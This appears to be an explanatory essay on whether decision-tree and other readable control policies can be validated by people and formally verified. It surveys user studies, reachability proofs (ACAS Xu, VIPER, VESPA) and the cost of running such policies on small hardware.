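In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can validate behaviour from formal rules. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a language for rules about how values change over time, such as "always stay two squares away from a red player" or "reach the flag within 30 steps". Researchers often claim that such rules are readable. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this kind of claim, and none had tested it on people other than their own authors.

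Their own experiment had 62 adult participants, of whom 13 were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60. A case consisted of a map for a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's plans. Blue had to fetch the flag and bring it home without running into the red players, who never moved. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. If not, they had to say whether no plan could meet it or some plan that met it could lose. After instructions and practice questions with feedback, they saw the specification as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree.

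On average, participants got 45% of the cases right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing randomly among the three answers would give 33%, and answering "valid" every time would give about 50%, because half of the 60 specifications were valid.

The participants leaned towards answering "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. This bias is especially harmful in validation, where the faulty cases matter most. Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an earlier experiment with students and researchers who already knew a related logic.

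Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small for confidence to be a useful guide to accuracy. The 13 who knew formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong, with no significant difference between the two.

The tree format didn't produce significantly better answers than the formula or the text. This counts against the idea that people can validate something just because it is shown as a tree. However, the trees in this experiment represented specifications, which allow many plans, and participants had to consider all of them. A policy with one action per state leaves much less to imagine. Still, a reader of the cruise-control policy has a similar problem when checking whether staying in neutral will end in a crash, because they have to follow the consequences over several steps.

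### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistakes

Other evidence suggests that people can understand how a model works and still fail to notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features, such as the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The model used either two features or eight, and some participants saw the weights while others saw only the predictions. Everybody saw the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

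In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing what it would predict. To see whether people would catch a mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was too high. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, found the same effect. For a less unusual apartment, with two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved away from the model's price.

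Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights overloaded people with information, so they failed to notice how odd the apartment was. The participants were members of the public using a price model, and engineers reading a control policy may do better. But an engineer could easily make the same mistake by correctly following each test in a tree to "brake" without asking whether braking is sensible.

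### Experiments on tree policies

A few recent studies have tested people on tree policies. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes an experiment with 30 participants who had training in reinforcement learning, and *ReShap* (2026) describes one with 50. In both, participants saw a decision tree and states from the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and were asked which action the tree would select. The researchers measured the share of correct answers and, after four trials, asked participants to rate their trust in the tree on a five-point scale.

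A perfect score on this task would show only that people can trace a single decision. The participants didn't have to judge whether the action was good, so the task doesn't measure how well they detect faults. The trust ratings don't measure this either, because high trust in a faulty tree would be a bad result, and people who validate rules can be equally confident when they are right and when they are wrong.

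In some user studies of tree policies, participants never read the tree. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), 20 volunteers played a cooperative cooking game alongside agents, including one controlled by a policy tree. This can show whether the agent is a good partner, but not whether anyone understands its tree. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses the number of leaves as a proxy for readability and acknowledges that controlled user studies are still needed to find out whether pruning helps people.

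*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) comes closer to testing comprehension. It compares two ways of summarising the policies of several agents that work together. The older one shows a separate graph for each agent, and the newer one emphasises how their tasks fit together. In a study with 20 participants, the newer summary helped people answer questions about coordination more accurately, but they showed only a limited preference for it. In the study by Siu and colleagues, participants preferred the English text but did no better with it. So presentation can affect how well people understand a policy, but designers can't find the best one by asking people which they like.

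### Would better conditions help?

As supporters of inspectable policies can reply, a trained engineer with a five-node tree, familiar predicates and a simulator is probably much better able to validate a controller than a volunteer with a temporal-logic formula. But the evidence that each of these advantages helps is weaker than one might expect.

Smaller models are easier to predict. In the apartment experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's output, and their own price estimates were the least accurate. But people who saw only two weights still weren't good at catching the model's mistakes. Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity, although their specifications were all fairly short (17 to 49 symbols) and there was a slight trend towards more errors on the longer ones. Very large trees are surely worse than small ones, but it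 is unclear whether making an already readable tree smaller helps people find faults in it.

Familiar predicates spare the reader from decoding symbols, but they can also mislead. Siu and colleagues describe earlier research on computer scientists trained in the specification language Z. When a specification referred to real things, these experts tended to reason from what they knew about those things instead of from what the specification stated. An engineer who reads "distance > 10" may similarly assume that it means the distance from bumper to bumper, when in the model it is the distance between the centres of the two cars.

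Training seems to help a little. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, familiarity with formal methods correlated with higher scores, but only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match). In the earlier research on Z, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Siu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that practice in auditing, where people learn to look for ways to break rules, might work better than practice in writing rules.

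The follow-up by Hurley and colleagues is the closest there is to a test of simulation. Participants judged whether a specification would always make an agent win a grid game, in which it had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming too close to the red players. One group only judged the specifications. A second group also steered the agent around the map to create example runs, and a third did the same with feedback on whether their runs met the specification. Average accuracy was 65%, and the three groups did not differ significantly. This figure isn't comparable with the 45% in the first experiment, because participants here did a different task and answered a yes-or-no question.

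This result is disappointing for the use of examples, but it doesn't rule out simulation for tree policies. The simulator in dtControl 2.0 shows what the controller does, whereas Hurley and colleagues' participants had to think up runs themselves and could easily miss the one that loses. An engineer who starts a simulator only from ordinary states can miss a losing run too.

The last two apartment experiments gave the most encouraging results. In the third, 1,000 new participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights were better at correcting its mistakes than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out unusual apartments, shown to some participants, almost eliminated the harm from showing the weights. An engineer can easily copy both changes by choosing a set of states, including some strange ones, writing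 down the expected action for each before opening the tree, and then tracing the cause of every mismatch.

dtControl 2.0 offers a more ambitious version of the same idea. An expert can enter a rule they expect the controller to follow, and the tool immediately shows how well it separates the states in the table. If a rule that ought to work does so badly, then either the expert or the model is wrong. Ashok and colleagues measured what such rules do to the size of a tree, but not whether they help people to find faults.

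### What a reviewer should record

"An engineer read the tree and found no problems" is weak evidence, because many people in these experiments would have approved a faulty specification and felt sure about it. A reviewer can make the reading more useful by recording:

- the versions of the tree, table, model and specification, and whether the conversion removed any actions or ignored any states;
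- who read the tree, how long they took, what they knew about the machine, and whether they had helped to build the controller;
- the actions they expected in a list of states, written down before they saw the tree;
- which leaves they read and which they skipped;
- every oddity they noticed, including those they dismissed, with its source and the check that settled the matter;
- how well they did on trees with planted faults.

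Planting faults is the only item on this list that tests how well the reviewer spots mistakes. A colleague copies the model several times, introduces a mistake into some of the copies, such as the wrong braking strength for the front car, and generates a new tree from each copy. The reviewer judges all the trees without knowing which models are faulty. Some of the models have to be sound, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

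A reviewer who finds all ten planted faults has shown, at the 95% confidence level, only that they catch at least about 74% of faults like these. If they detect each fault independently with probability p, the chance of finding all ten is p¹⁰, which is about 5% when p = 0.74. Real modelling errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones, since a colleague can only plant mistakes that somebody has already thought of.

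## Proving that a controller is safe

A person who reads a policy can easily miss a run that ends in a crash. A closed-loop proof covers every run, as long as the model of the system is right. The third premise of the argument for inspectable policies was that a readable form makes such a proof easier. There is some good evidence that it does for small decision trees. But most of the proofs cover short runs of simple systems, and tools for neural networks have improved since researchers first compared them with decision trees.

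### A heater that stays in range for ever

Suppose a room starts at any temperature from 19 to 21 degrees and has to stay in that range. A controller reads the temperature once a minute. If it is 20 degrees or below, the controller switches the heater on, and the room warms by 1 degree over the next minute. If it is above 20, the controller switches the heater off, and the room cools by 1 degree.

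Nobody can simulate every starting temperature, because there are infinitely many. Reachability analysis moves whole sets of temperatures instead:

1. Split the range [19, 21] at the point where the action changes. This gives [19, 20], where the heater is on, and (20, 21], where it is off. The round bracket means that 20 itself is left out.
2. Move each part. [19, 20] becomes [20, 21], and (20, 21] becomes (19, 20].
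3. Put the parts back together. After one minute, every possible temperature is in (19, 21], which lies inside the original range.

This proves that the room is safe for all time, because it ends the minute back in the range where it started. The same argument then applies to every later minute. A set that the system can never leave is called an invariant. If engineers can't find one, they can repeat the three steps a fixed number of times, but the proof then covers only that many minutes.

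Suppose somebody types 20.5 instead of 20. Few readers would see anything wrong with "heater on at 20.5 or below", and tests that start at 19, 20 and 21 degrees all pass. The set calculation fails immediately, because [19, 20.5] becomes [20, 21.5], which extends above 21. An engineer can find the cause by working backwards. The heater warms the room above 21 if it starts in (20, 20.5], and warms it into that interval if it starts in (19, 19.5]. For example, a room that starts at 19.2 degrees goes to 20.2 and then to 21.2, which is a counterexample. The room stays in range from all other starting temperatures.

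In *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, Gupta and Hwang (2020) combine the two directions. They first calculate forwards from the permitted starting states to decide whether the controller is safe. If it isn't, they calculate backwards from the unsafe states to find the starting states from which engineers can still use it.

The proof also depends on the numbers in the model. If the thermometer can be wrong by half a degree, the original controller may switch the heater on when the room is really at 20.5 degrees, which takes it to 21.5. The range [19, 21] is then no longer an invariant, although [18.5, 21.5] is. Gupta and Hwang handle model errors similarly. Their model is itself a neural network trained on data, so they estimate bounds on its prediction error and always assume the worst error within them. This makes the proof more cautious, but the bounds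 are estimates, and the real error could be larger.

### Why trees are easier to split

The first step was easy for the heater because its policy shows where the action changes. A decision tree with simple predicates has the same advantage in several dimensions, because it divides the states into boxes, one for each leaf. If the set of possible states is also a box, a test such as "distance > 10" cuts it exactly into two smaller boxes. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for tree policies that relies on these exact cuts.

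When a system moves, a box around its possible states can also include impossible ones. Suppose a car's position is between 0 and 1 metre and its speed is between 0 and 1 metre per second. One second later, its position is the old position plus the speed, so it is between 0 and 2 metres. The smallest box around the possible states includes a car at 2 metres with a speed of 0, which is impossible because a car can reach 2 metres only if its speed is 1. The box has twice the area of the true set, and the analysis must include the impossible states in later steps.

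Engineers call this over-approximation. Because the box still contains every real state, a "safe" verdict from VESPA is a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm. The tool can also use zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with parallel opposite sides. These follow the car's motion exactly, but the cuts become inexact because part of a zonotope usually isn't a zonotope.

The number of pieces also grows. If a tree has four leaves and every set falls across all four at every step, ten steps produce more than a million pieces. The number is rarely that high, because many sets fall into a single leaf and VESPA discards any set that lies inside another set with the same action. Still, larger trees and longer runs produce more pieces, and the verifier has to keep them all in memory.

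A neural network has no list of boundaries that a verifier can use to divide up the inputs. Most of the networks in this section are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A verifier can treat each unit as two cases. Once it fixes the case for every unit, the network is just a weighted sum of its inputs, which is easy to analyse. But a network with 300 units has 2^300 combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90, which is too many to check one by one. Many of them are impossible, and a good tool can rule out large groups at once.

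The alternative is to approximate by calculating bounds on the network's output for a whole set of inputs. If the bounds are too loose, the proof can fail even though the controller is safe. For example, a tool might establish only that the heater may be on or off anywhere between 19 and 21 degrees. It would then conclude that the room could be anywhere from 18 to 22 degrees a minute later, and the proof would fail.

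Modern tools start with bounds and, where the bounds are too loose, split the problem into cases, so the number of cases grows for networks as well. The advantage of a tree is that its cases are already listed, and a small tree has few.

### VIPER's proofs

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues compared how quickly a computer can check the robustness of a tree extracted with VIPER and of a neural network. Robustness is how far the state can change before the controller changes its action. For the heater at 18.5 degrees, it is 1.5 degrees. For a larger tree, a program calculates the distance to the nearest state in each leaf with a different action and keeps the smallest distance.

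They did this for the 769-node Pong tree at five random states, and each took just under 2.9 seconds. They then used Reluplex, a leading solver for neural networks at the time, to answer the same question about a neural policy. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Its answers were also less precise, accurate to within 0.1 instead of 0.00001.

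This is a large difference, but the comparison is narrow. The tree imitated a network that worked on images of the screen, so Bastani and colleagues had to train a different network for the comparison, one that took positions and speeds as numbers. They also compared robustness at only five states. And robustness is a property of single decisions, so it isn't the same as safety. For example, a heater that never switches off is perfectly robust, but it can overheat the room.

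The tree's size also greatly affected how long the calculations took. The older method, DAgger, needed a tree of 7,967 nodes to get the same perfect score, and each robustness calculation took 36 to 40 seconds. That is slower than the quickest Reluplex run but much faster than the other four.

Their more interesting proof covers the closed loop of a simplified Pong game. A ball bounces off the walls and ceiling, and the controller loses if the ball gets past its paddle at the bottom. VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes, which played perfectly in tests, like the network it came from. To prove that the tree never loses, Bastani and colleagues tried to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. This works like the heater proof, because a ball that always returns never gets past the paddle.

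The motion of the ball and the decisions of the tree are both piecewise linear. Bastani and colleagues could therefore write the claim that the controller never loses as a formula of linear inequalities and give it to Z3, a general-purpose solver. Z3 found a counterexample: when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. After either of two small repairs, Z3 proved the claim. Each calculation took at most five seconds.

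So the proof revealed a fault that the tests had missed. Bastani and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original network did not have this fault, so extraction had added it. They had no way of checking the network for other faults, so we can't tell which controller was safer before the repair. A safety proof for an extracted tree applies only to the tree, which may need repairs that the network didn't. Converting a table exactly can't add faults, because the decisions stay the same.

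In the third example, the cart-pole exercise, a tree with only three nodes earned a perfect score over 200 steps. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up, but only for the first 10 steps. The proof also replaces the true equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is good while the pole is nearly upright.

They also wanted to prove that a cart-pole controller is stable, meaning that the pole settles back towards the upright position after a small disturbance. Neither the extracted tree nor the original network was stable. Both had perfect scores, but a perfect score only requires that the pole not fall. They instead extracted a different tree from a classical controller with stability guarantees. The proof for that tree took 3.9 seconds and covers states in which every variable is within 0.03 of the goal.

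### What a perfect score can hide

In 2026, König and colleagues tried to prove safety on cart-pole for 200 steps instead of 10. They trained 21 trees with VIPER and 32 tree policies with SYMPOL, a newer method that learns trees directly by reinforcement learning. From each group they selected three with an average score of at least 490 out of 500.

All six passed the check for 10 steps, so the earlier proof was correct for the steps it covered. None of them passed for 200 steps, and the verifier could guarantee only 27 steps for one of them.

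Since an "unsafe" verdict can be a false alarm, König and colleagues also looked for real failures by simulation. They found some for two of the six policies, both VIPER trees. One, a tree of depth 10, failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states. A tester who ran 1,000 episodes would have about one chance in 8,000 of seeing a failure, and would need about 25 million episodes for a 95% chance. The other four policies may or may not be safe for the full 200 steps.

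In cart-pole, the controller earns a point for every step until it fails, so the score measures exactly what the specification requires. The score still didn't show which policies were safe, because a very rare failure barely changes an average over many good runs. Like a tree, a neural network could have a perfect score and still fail in rare cases, which is a good reason to want a proof for any kind of policy.

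Proving safety over many steps can be difficult for the verifier even when the policy is small. On cart-pole, which has four state variables, it guaranteed an average of 64 steps for a set of SYMPOL trees with a depth of 7 and at most 128 leaves each. König and colleagues then retrained these trees in a loop and checked each new version. In 40 of the 48 runs, the loop ended because the verifier ran out of memory, and no run produced a proof for all 200 steps.

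False alarms probably account for part of the shortfall. In one check, the researchers took the part of the starting region that led to the first violation and split it into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, the verifier could then guarantee more steps for every box. The error in each step was tiny, but it accumulates when a slightly enlarged box overlaps a neighbouring leaf and the verifier has to follow an extra piece with a different action.

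The same verifier did much better on a problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The state has only two variables, position and speed, and the verifier could complete proofs over the full 200 steps. False alarms were also rare. In a separate check with coarser starting regions, 2,737 regions had no proof, and 98.6% of these contained a starting state from which the car failed to reach the goal in time.

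### The aircraft that turn and still collide

The best-known attempt to verify a neural controller concerns ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X, which warns of mid-air collisions and advises how to avoid them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) explains that the system's designers calculated the policy in advance from a probabilistic model and stored it as a large table. Because the table was so large, researchers proposed replacing it with neural networks that take up about a thousandth of the space.

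The system has 45 of these networks and selects one based on its previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude (nine values). Each network has six layers of 50 ReLU units. It takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and both speeds, and chooses one of five actions: do nothing, turn gently left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or turn sharply left or right at 3 degrees per second.

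In 2017, Guy Katz and others introduced Reluplex and used it to prove several properties of these networks. One is that the system orders a turn if the other aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards the system's own aircraft. The proofs cover continuous ranges of distances, angles and speeds, even though nobody could read the networks.

But such a property covers only one decision at a time. A controller that ordered a left turn one second and a right turn the next would satisfy it, yet its aircraft would still fly almost straight at the other one. (The Pong paddle failed in a similar way.) To show that the aircraft don't collide, engineers have to analyse the networks together with the aircraft's motion.

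Bak and Tran did this under assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows all advice exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the other one flies in a straight line. The specification counts it as a failure if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. Their method works backwards from these failures:

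1. Divide the failure states into small cells.
2. For each cell and each possible turn, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to points on a grid and run the network on each point. Keep only the points where it really orders that turn.
4. Repeat from the remaining states until none are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart (10 nautical miles), where the system begins to operate.

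If the calculation gets as far back as step 4's starting distance, the version that rounds its inputs has a run that begins normally and ends in a failure. Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found runs in which the original networks, without any rounding, also let the aircraft collide. With tighter limits on the controlled aircraft's speed, they could prove the rounded version safe.

This result counts against the networks but supports the idea that neural controllers can be verified. Bak and Tran only had to run each network many times, not analyse its internals, so its size and design hardly mattered. Rounding in effect turns the network back into a finite table, which is feasible only when the network has few inputs.

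The result also doesn't show that a readable policy would have been safer, since a tree that copied all the networks' decisions would lead to the same collisions. Finding a collision with the networks isn't enough to determine whether the fault came from the compression or was already in the table. The networks came from an early prototype, so the result doesn't apply to every version of ACAS X.

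### More decisions, weaker proofs

A controller that makes decisions more often can react to problems sooner, which usually improves control, but it also gives a verifier more steps to analyse in the same period. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) measured how much the extra steps matter for a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway using images from a camera on the wing.

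Nobody can describe all the images the camera might capture, so a second neural network generates small images from the aircraft's position and heading, as in earlier work. The analysis divides the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculates from which of them the aircraft is certain to stay on the runway. The guarantee covers 90% of the cells at one decision per second, 76% at ten and 0% at a hundred. It covers fewer cells at higher rates because small approximation errors accumulate with every step. The remaining cells are undetermined, and many may be safe.

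To avoid this, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues modelled a controller that adjusts the steering continuously. In each cell, they replaced the network with a linear formula plus a margin of error, and they obtained a guarantee for 84% of the cells. The guarantee is sound only if the margin covers everything the network does in that cell. They tried to check this with two leading tools, but about 80% of the checks were inconclusive, even though one tool was allowed 12 hours. Most of the 84% therefore depends on margins that nobody has proved to be large enough.

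They suspect that the form of the questions was partly responsible, because each compared the network's output with a formula containing its inputs, and the standard format of the time was not designed for such comparisons.

### What tools for neural networks can do now

Since Reluplex, an annual competition called VNN-COMP has tested tools on such questions about single decisions. Each tool receives a network, a set of inputs, a condition and a time limit. It must prove that the condition holds for all the inputs or find an input that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 teams took part and ranks 13 tools. Eight teams took part the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

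The winner in 2026 was α,β-CROWN, one of the two tools that had struggled with the runway questions. It calculates linear bounds on the output of every layer. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases, and it uses a graphics processor for speed. It supports many kinds of network, including transformers, the type behind today's language models. The benchmarks still include the ACAS Xu networks, along with newer additions such as large image classifiers.

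The Reluplex times in the VIPER comparison are therefore a poor guide to how long verifying a neural network would take today. Repeating the Pong experiment with α,β-CROWN would be easy, and until somebody does, we don't know how much of the tree's advantage remains.

Ladner and colleagues nevertheless write that neural network verification "remains an open problem". The competition's ranking is consistent with this because it compares the tools with each other. The best tool on a benchmark gets 100 points even if it solved only some of the tasks.

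An assessor can also get some idea from the rules of how far to trust such a tool. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a guess improves the expected score only if it has a more than 94% chance of being right. But the organisers generally don't know the correct answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample, but nobody would notice if every tool made the same mistake and "proved" something false.

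Rounding is another difficulty. Many proofs treat the network's numbers as exact, but real computers round them, and two programs can round the same network's output differently. In 2026, the organisers ran every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If a counterexample violated the condition only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still got its points, but the result could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that this makes borderline cases reproducible but still dependent on the software.

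A tree with simple predicates avoids most rounding errors, because comparing a measurement with a threshold requires no arithmetic. Computing the system's motion still does, so VESPA rounds all its bounds outwards, and its proofs also allow for rounding errors.

In 2026 the competition also introduced a new format, which can express properties that the old one could not, including linear relations between quantities and conditions on several uses of the same network. This should help with questions like the ones about the runway, and with closed loops, where the same network acts repeatedly. Tools may still be unable to answer these questions in time.

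Closed-loop verification has its own competition, ARCH-COMP, which includes a category for neural controllers. The category had five tools and 12 benchmarks in 2025, and the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues continues the series. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) describes yearly improvements, with some tools up to ten times faster than before on the same problem. Engineers therefore have tools for closed-loop proofs about neural controllers, but results on 12 benchmarks don't show whether those tools will work on a particular machine.

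### Turning the network into a tree for the proof

If trees are easier to verify, an engineer could convert the network into a tree that makes exactly the same decisions. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) do this in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree* by turning the cases of each ReLU unit into branches. Unlike VIPER, their method doesn't rely on examples, so the conversion can't add a fault.

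Their smallest example is a network with one ReLU unit and three actions. The unit outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The three actions receive the scores 0.001, 0 and the unit's output, and the network chooses the action with the highest score, or the first of them if there is a tie. The tree's first test separates the two cases of the unit:

```
x > 0?
 |-- no:  action 1
 |-- yes: x > 0.001?
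           |-- no:  action 1
           |-- yes: action 3
```

The second test compares the scores of actions 1 and 3. Action 2 never wins, so it doesn't appear. A solver that works on the network has to track the unit's output as an extra unknown, with its own either-or conditions. The tree doesn't have this unknown. A larger network has many such unknowns, and a proof over 50 steps has to include each one 50 times.

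Chang and colleagues compared the two forms on cart-pole and on a version of the valley problem. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network for the car in the valley and up to twice as fast for cart-pole, and the speedup was larger for networks with more layers. The conversion took less than a minute in every case. However, they used their own solver for both forms and left a broader comparison with the leading tools to future work. The gap might be smaller if the network were verified with α,β-CROWN.

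These speeds come from a method that analyses one or two steps at a time and puts a box around the result. Chang and colleagues also tried to put the entire run into a single formula, which avoids the errors from the boxes. In the valley problem, solving this formula took more than 60,000 seconds (nearly 17 hours) for runs longer than 38 steps with a network that has one hidden unit, and for runs longer than 64 steps with the equivalent three-leaf tree. On cart-pole, neither form could be solved within that time for more than 10 steps. A policy with only three leaves can hardly be the main difficulty, so most of it must come from following the motion over many steps.

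The size of the tree may also limit conversion. Chang and colleagues prove that the tree grows only polynomially with the width of the network's layers, but the exponent depends on the number of inputs and layers. For a network the size of those in ACAS Xu, with five inputs and six layers of 50 units, their formula gives about 10^40 nodes, ignoring constant factors. This is an upper bound, and the real tree could be much smaller, but the bound gives no reason to expect the method to work on a network of that size.

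The trees from this conversion are not meant for people to read, since their tests are weighted sums of the inputs and they can have a great many leaves. Chang and colleagues suggest using the tree only for the proof and leaving the network in the machine, since both choose the same action in every state. This gives the engineer the faster proof but not an inspectable policy. A tree that people can also read will usually have to be smaller and behave differently from the network, so it will need its own proof.

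## Putting the policy on the machine

A proof about a policy applies to the machine only if the program running on it matches the policy that the engineers checked. That program, which often runs on a small, cheap computer, must also fit in memory and choose each action in time, even in the slowest case. Small, readable policies do well on memory and speed, although most of the evidence comes from calculations and desktop computers. Whether the program matches the policy depends largely on sensors, scaling data and compilers, which can cause errors with a decision tree as easily as with a neural network.

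### What each form needs

dtControl can export a tree as code in C, a language widely used on small computers. Jackermeier and the tool's other developers print the code for the ten-room heating tree. Shortened and with comments added, it looks like this:

```
if (x[1] <= 20.625) {          // room 2
    if (x[4] <= 20.625) {      // room 5
        result[0] = 1.0f;      // first heater on
        result[1] = 1.0f;      // second heater on
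    } else {
        result[0] = 1.0f;
        result[1] = 0.0f;
    }
} else {
    ...                        // same test on room 5, first heater off
}
```

C arrays are indexed from 0, so x[1] is the temperature of room 2. The program makes two comparisons per decision and needs almost no memory. In a larger tree, the time for the slowest decision depends on the length of the longest path, not on the total number of tests. A tree with 599 leaves might need at most 10 tests per decision if it is well balanced, or as many as 598 if it is one long chain. Engineers can estimate the slowest decision time by multiplying the number of tests on the longest path by the slowest time for a single test.

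A tree can also reduce communication. If the sensors are far from the controller, a chip beside them can evaluate the tests and send only the number of the leaf. In one dtControl example, a cart-pole table has 271 states, so sending the state takes 9 bits per step. The determinised tree has six leaves, so 3 bits are enough.

A lookup table is fast, but memory is a problem because the table needs storage for every state. If the states form a regular grid, the program can calculate the right row number from the sensor readings. Otherwise it can search a sorted table, which takes at most 15 steps for the heating table's 26,244 states and 24 for the traffic table's 16.6 million.

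File sizes can exaggerate that problem. The cruise-control table that Uppaal Stratego wrote took up 418 MB, but most of that must be formatting. Three bits per state can record which of the three actions are allowed, so 295,615 states need 111 KB, plus whatever memory the program needs to find a state's row. That is too much for the smallest chips but not for many others. The traffic table would need 2 MB even with a single bit per state.

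A neural network needs storage for its weights and many multiplications and additions for each decision. A standard network does the same arithmetic for every state, so the time its slowest decision takes is easy to predict, perhaps easier than for a lopsided tree, but the amount of arithmetic is a problem. Small chips often work with 8 or 16 bits at a time, while networks usually store each weight in 32. Engineers can round the weights to fewer bits (quantisation), but this shifts the network's outputs slightly and can change the action when two actions have similar scores. The quantised network is then a different policy, so a proof about the original may not hold for it.

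*π-Light* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *SymLight* (Liao, Mei and Zhang, 2025) both argue that quantisation also harms performance, and give this as a reason to control traffic lights with short programs instead. *π-Light* cites earlier work for the claim and does not measure the loss on its own networks.

### Traffic lights and heating

At a junction, a phase is a set of movements that can safely have a green light together. The programs in π-Light give each pair of incoming and outgoing lanes a priority, add up the priorities for each phase, and turn the lights green for the phase with the highest total. The program that Gu and colleagues found for one junction in Hangzhou calculates the priority as follows:

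1. Add the number of waiting vehicles on the incoming lane.
2. Add the number of vehicles on that lane within 150 metres of the junction.
3. If the outgoing lane has more than 12 vehicles, subtract that number.

They tested such programs in a traffic simulator on six road networks, with ten versions of the traffic for each. The table below shows average travel times in seconds. MaxPressure is a simple handwritten rule, and the neural column shows the best of up to five neural controllers.

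| Road network | π-Light program | Best neural controller | MaxPressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou 1 | 90.5 | 102.9 | 121.2 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 118.6 | 121.0 | 138.7 |
| Manhattan | 204.3 | 195.6 | 315.8 |
| Atlanta | 231.2 | 248.5 | 261.0 |
| Jinan | 275.1 | 295.2 | 340.1 |
| Los Angeles | 437.4 | 489.9 | 588.2 |

The readable program performed best everywhere except Manhattan, so making it small didn't require sacrificing performance. Gu and colleagues calculated that it needs only slightly more memory and arithmetic than MaxPressure. They name two chips that could run it, one with 512 bytes of working memory and one with 2 KB, but they don't report running it on either.

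*Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives more precise figures than earlier work. Its method uses a language model to propose short scoring formulas that imitate a trained neural controller. Replacing the neural controller FRAP with such a formula cuts the stored numbers from 5,476 bytes to an average of 47, and the arithmetic for one decision from 183,676 operations to 80. These figures are also calculated, and they leave out the program code, working memory and the processing of sensor data. Xie and colleagues say the chips in their comparison are reference points, "not verified deployment limits".

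The formulas are also different policies from the networks. On average, they chose the same phase as FRAP in 63% of recorded decisions, though average travel time fell by 12%. For TinyLight, a network designed for small devices, travel time rose by 8% on average. For EcoLight, which only decides whether to keep the current phase or move to the next, it rose by 18%, even though the formulas agreed with the network 84% of the time. Xie and colleagues attribute this to switching errors that accumulate. Counting agreements can therefore mislead, as it did in Bastani and colleagues' constructed example.

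Whether the saving in arithmetic matters depends on the deadline. As a rough guess, a chip without hardware for decimal numbers needs 100 clock cycles per operation. At 16 MHz, FRAP would then take a little over a second to decide, and the formula half a millisecond. In Gu and colleagues' simulations, changing the lights involves three seconds of yellow, so even FRAP might be fast enough. The memory it needs would be a bigger obstacle on the smallest chips.

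An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, built decision trees to control heating in a simulated five-zone building in two cities, with 1,199 nodes for Pittsburgh and 3,291 for Tucson. A decision took 0.19 milliseconds on average, against 213 and 326 milliseconds for two earlier methods. All three are easily fast enough, because the controller only makes a decision every 15 minutes. The benefit would be cheaper hardware, but An and colleagues list only a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, and they don't report memory use.

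The earlier methods use a neural network to predict temperatures, not as the policy, and one of them tries 1,000 sequences of settings, each 20 steps long, before every decision. Most of the thousandfold speedup therefore comes from doing this planning in advance. A neural policy trained in advance would also avoid planning before each decision. Kohler and colleagues' networks took only about six times as long as their tree programs.

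The 0.19 milliseconds is also an average, with a standard deviation of 0.44 milliseconds, so some decisions must have taken much longer. The desktop software probably caused more of this variation than the tree did, but engineers need to know the longest a decision can take on the actual device.

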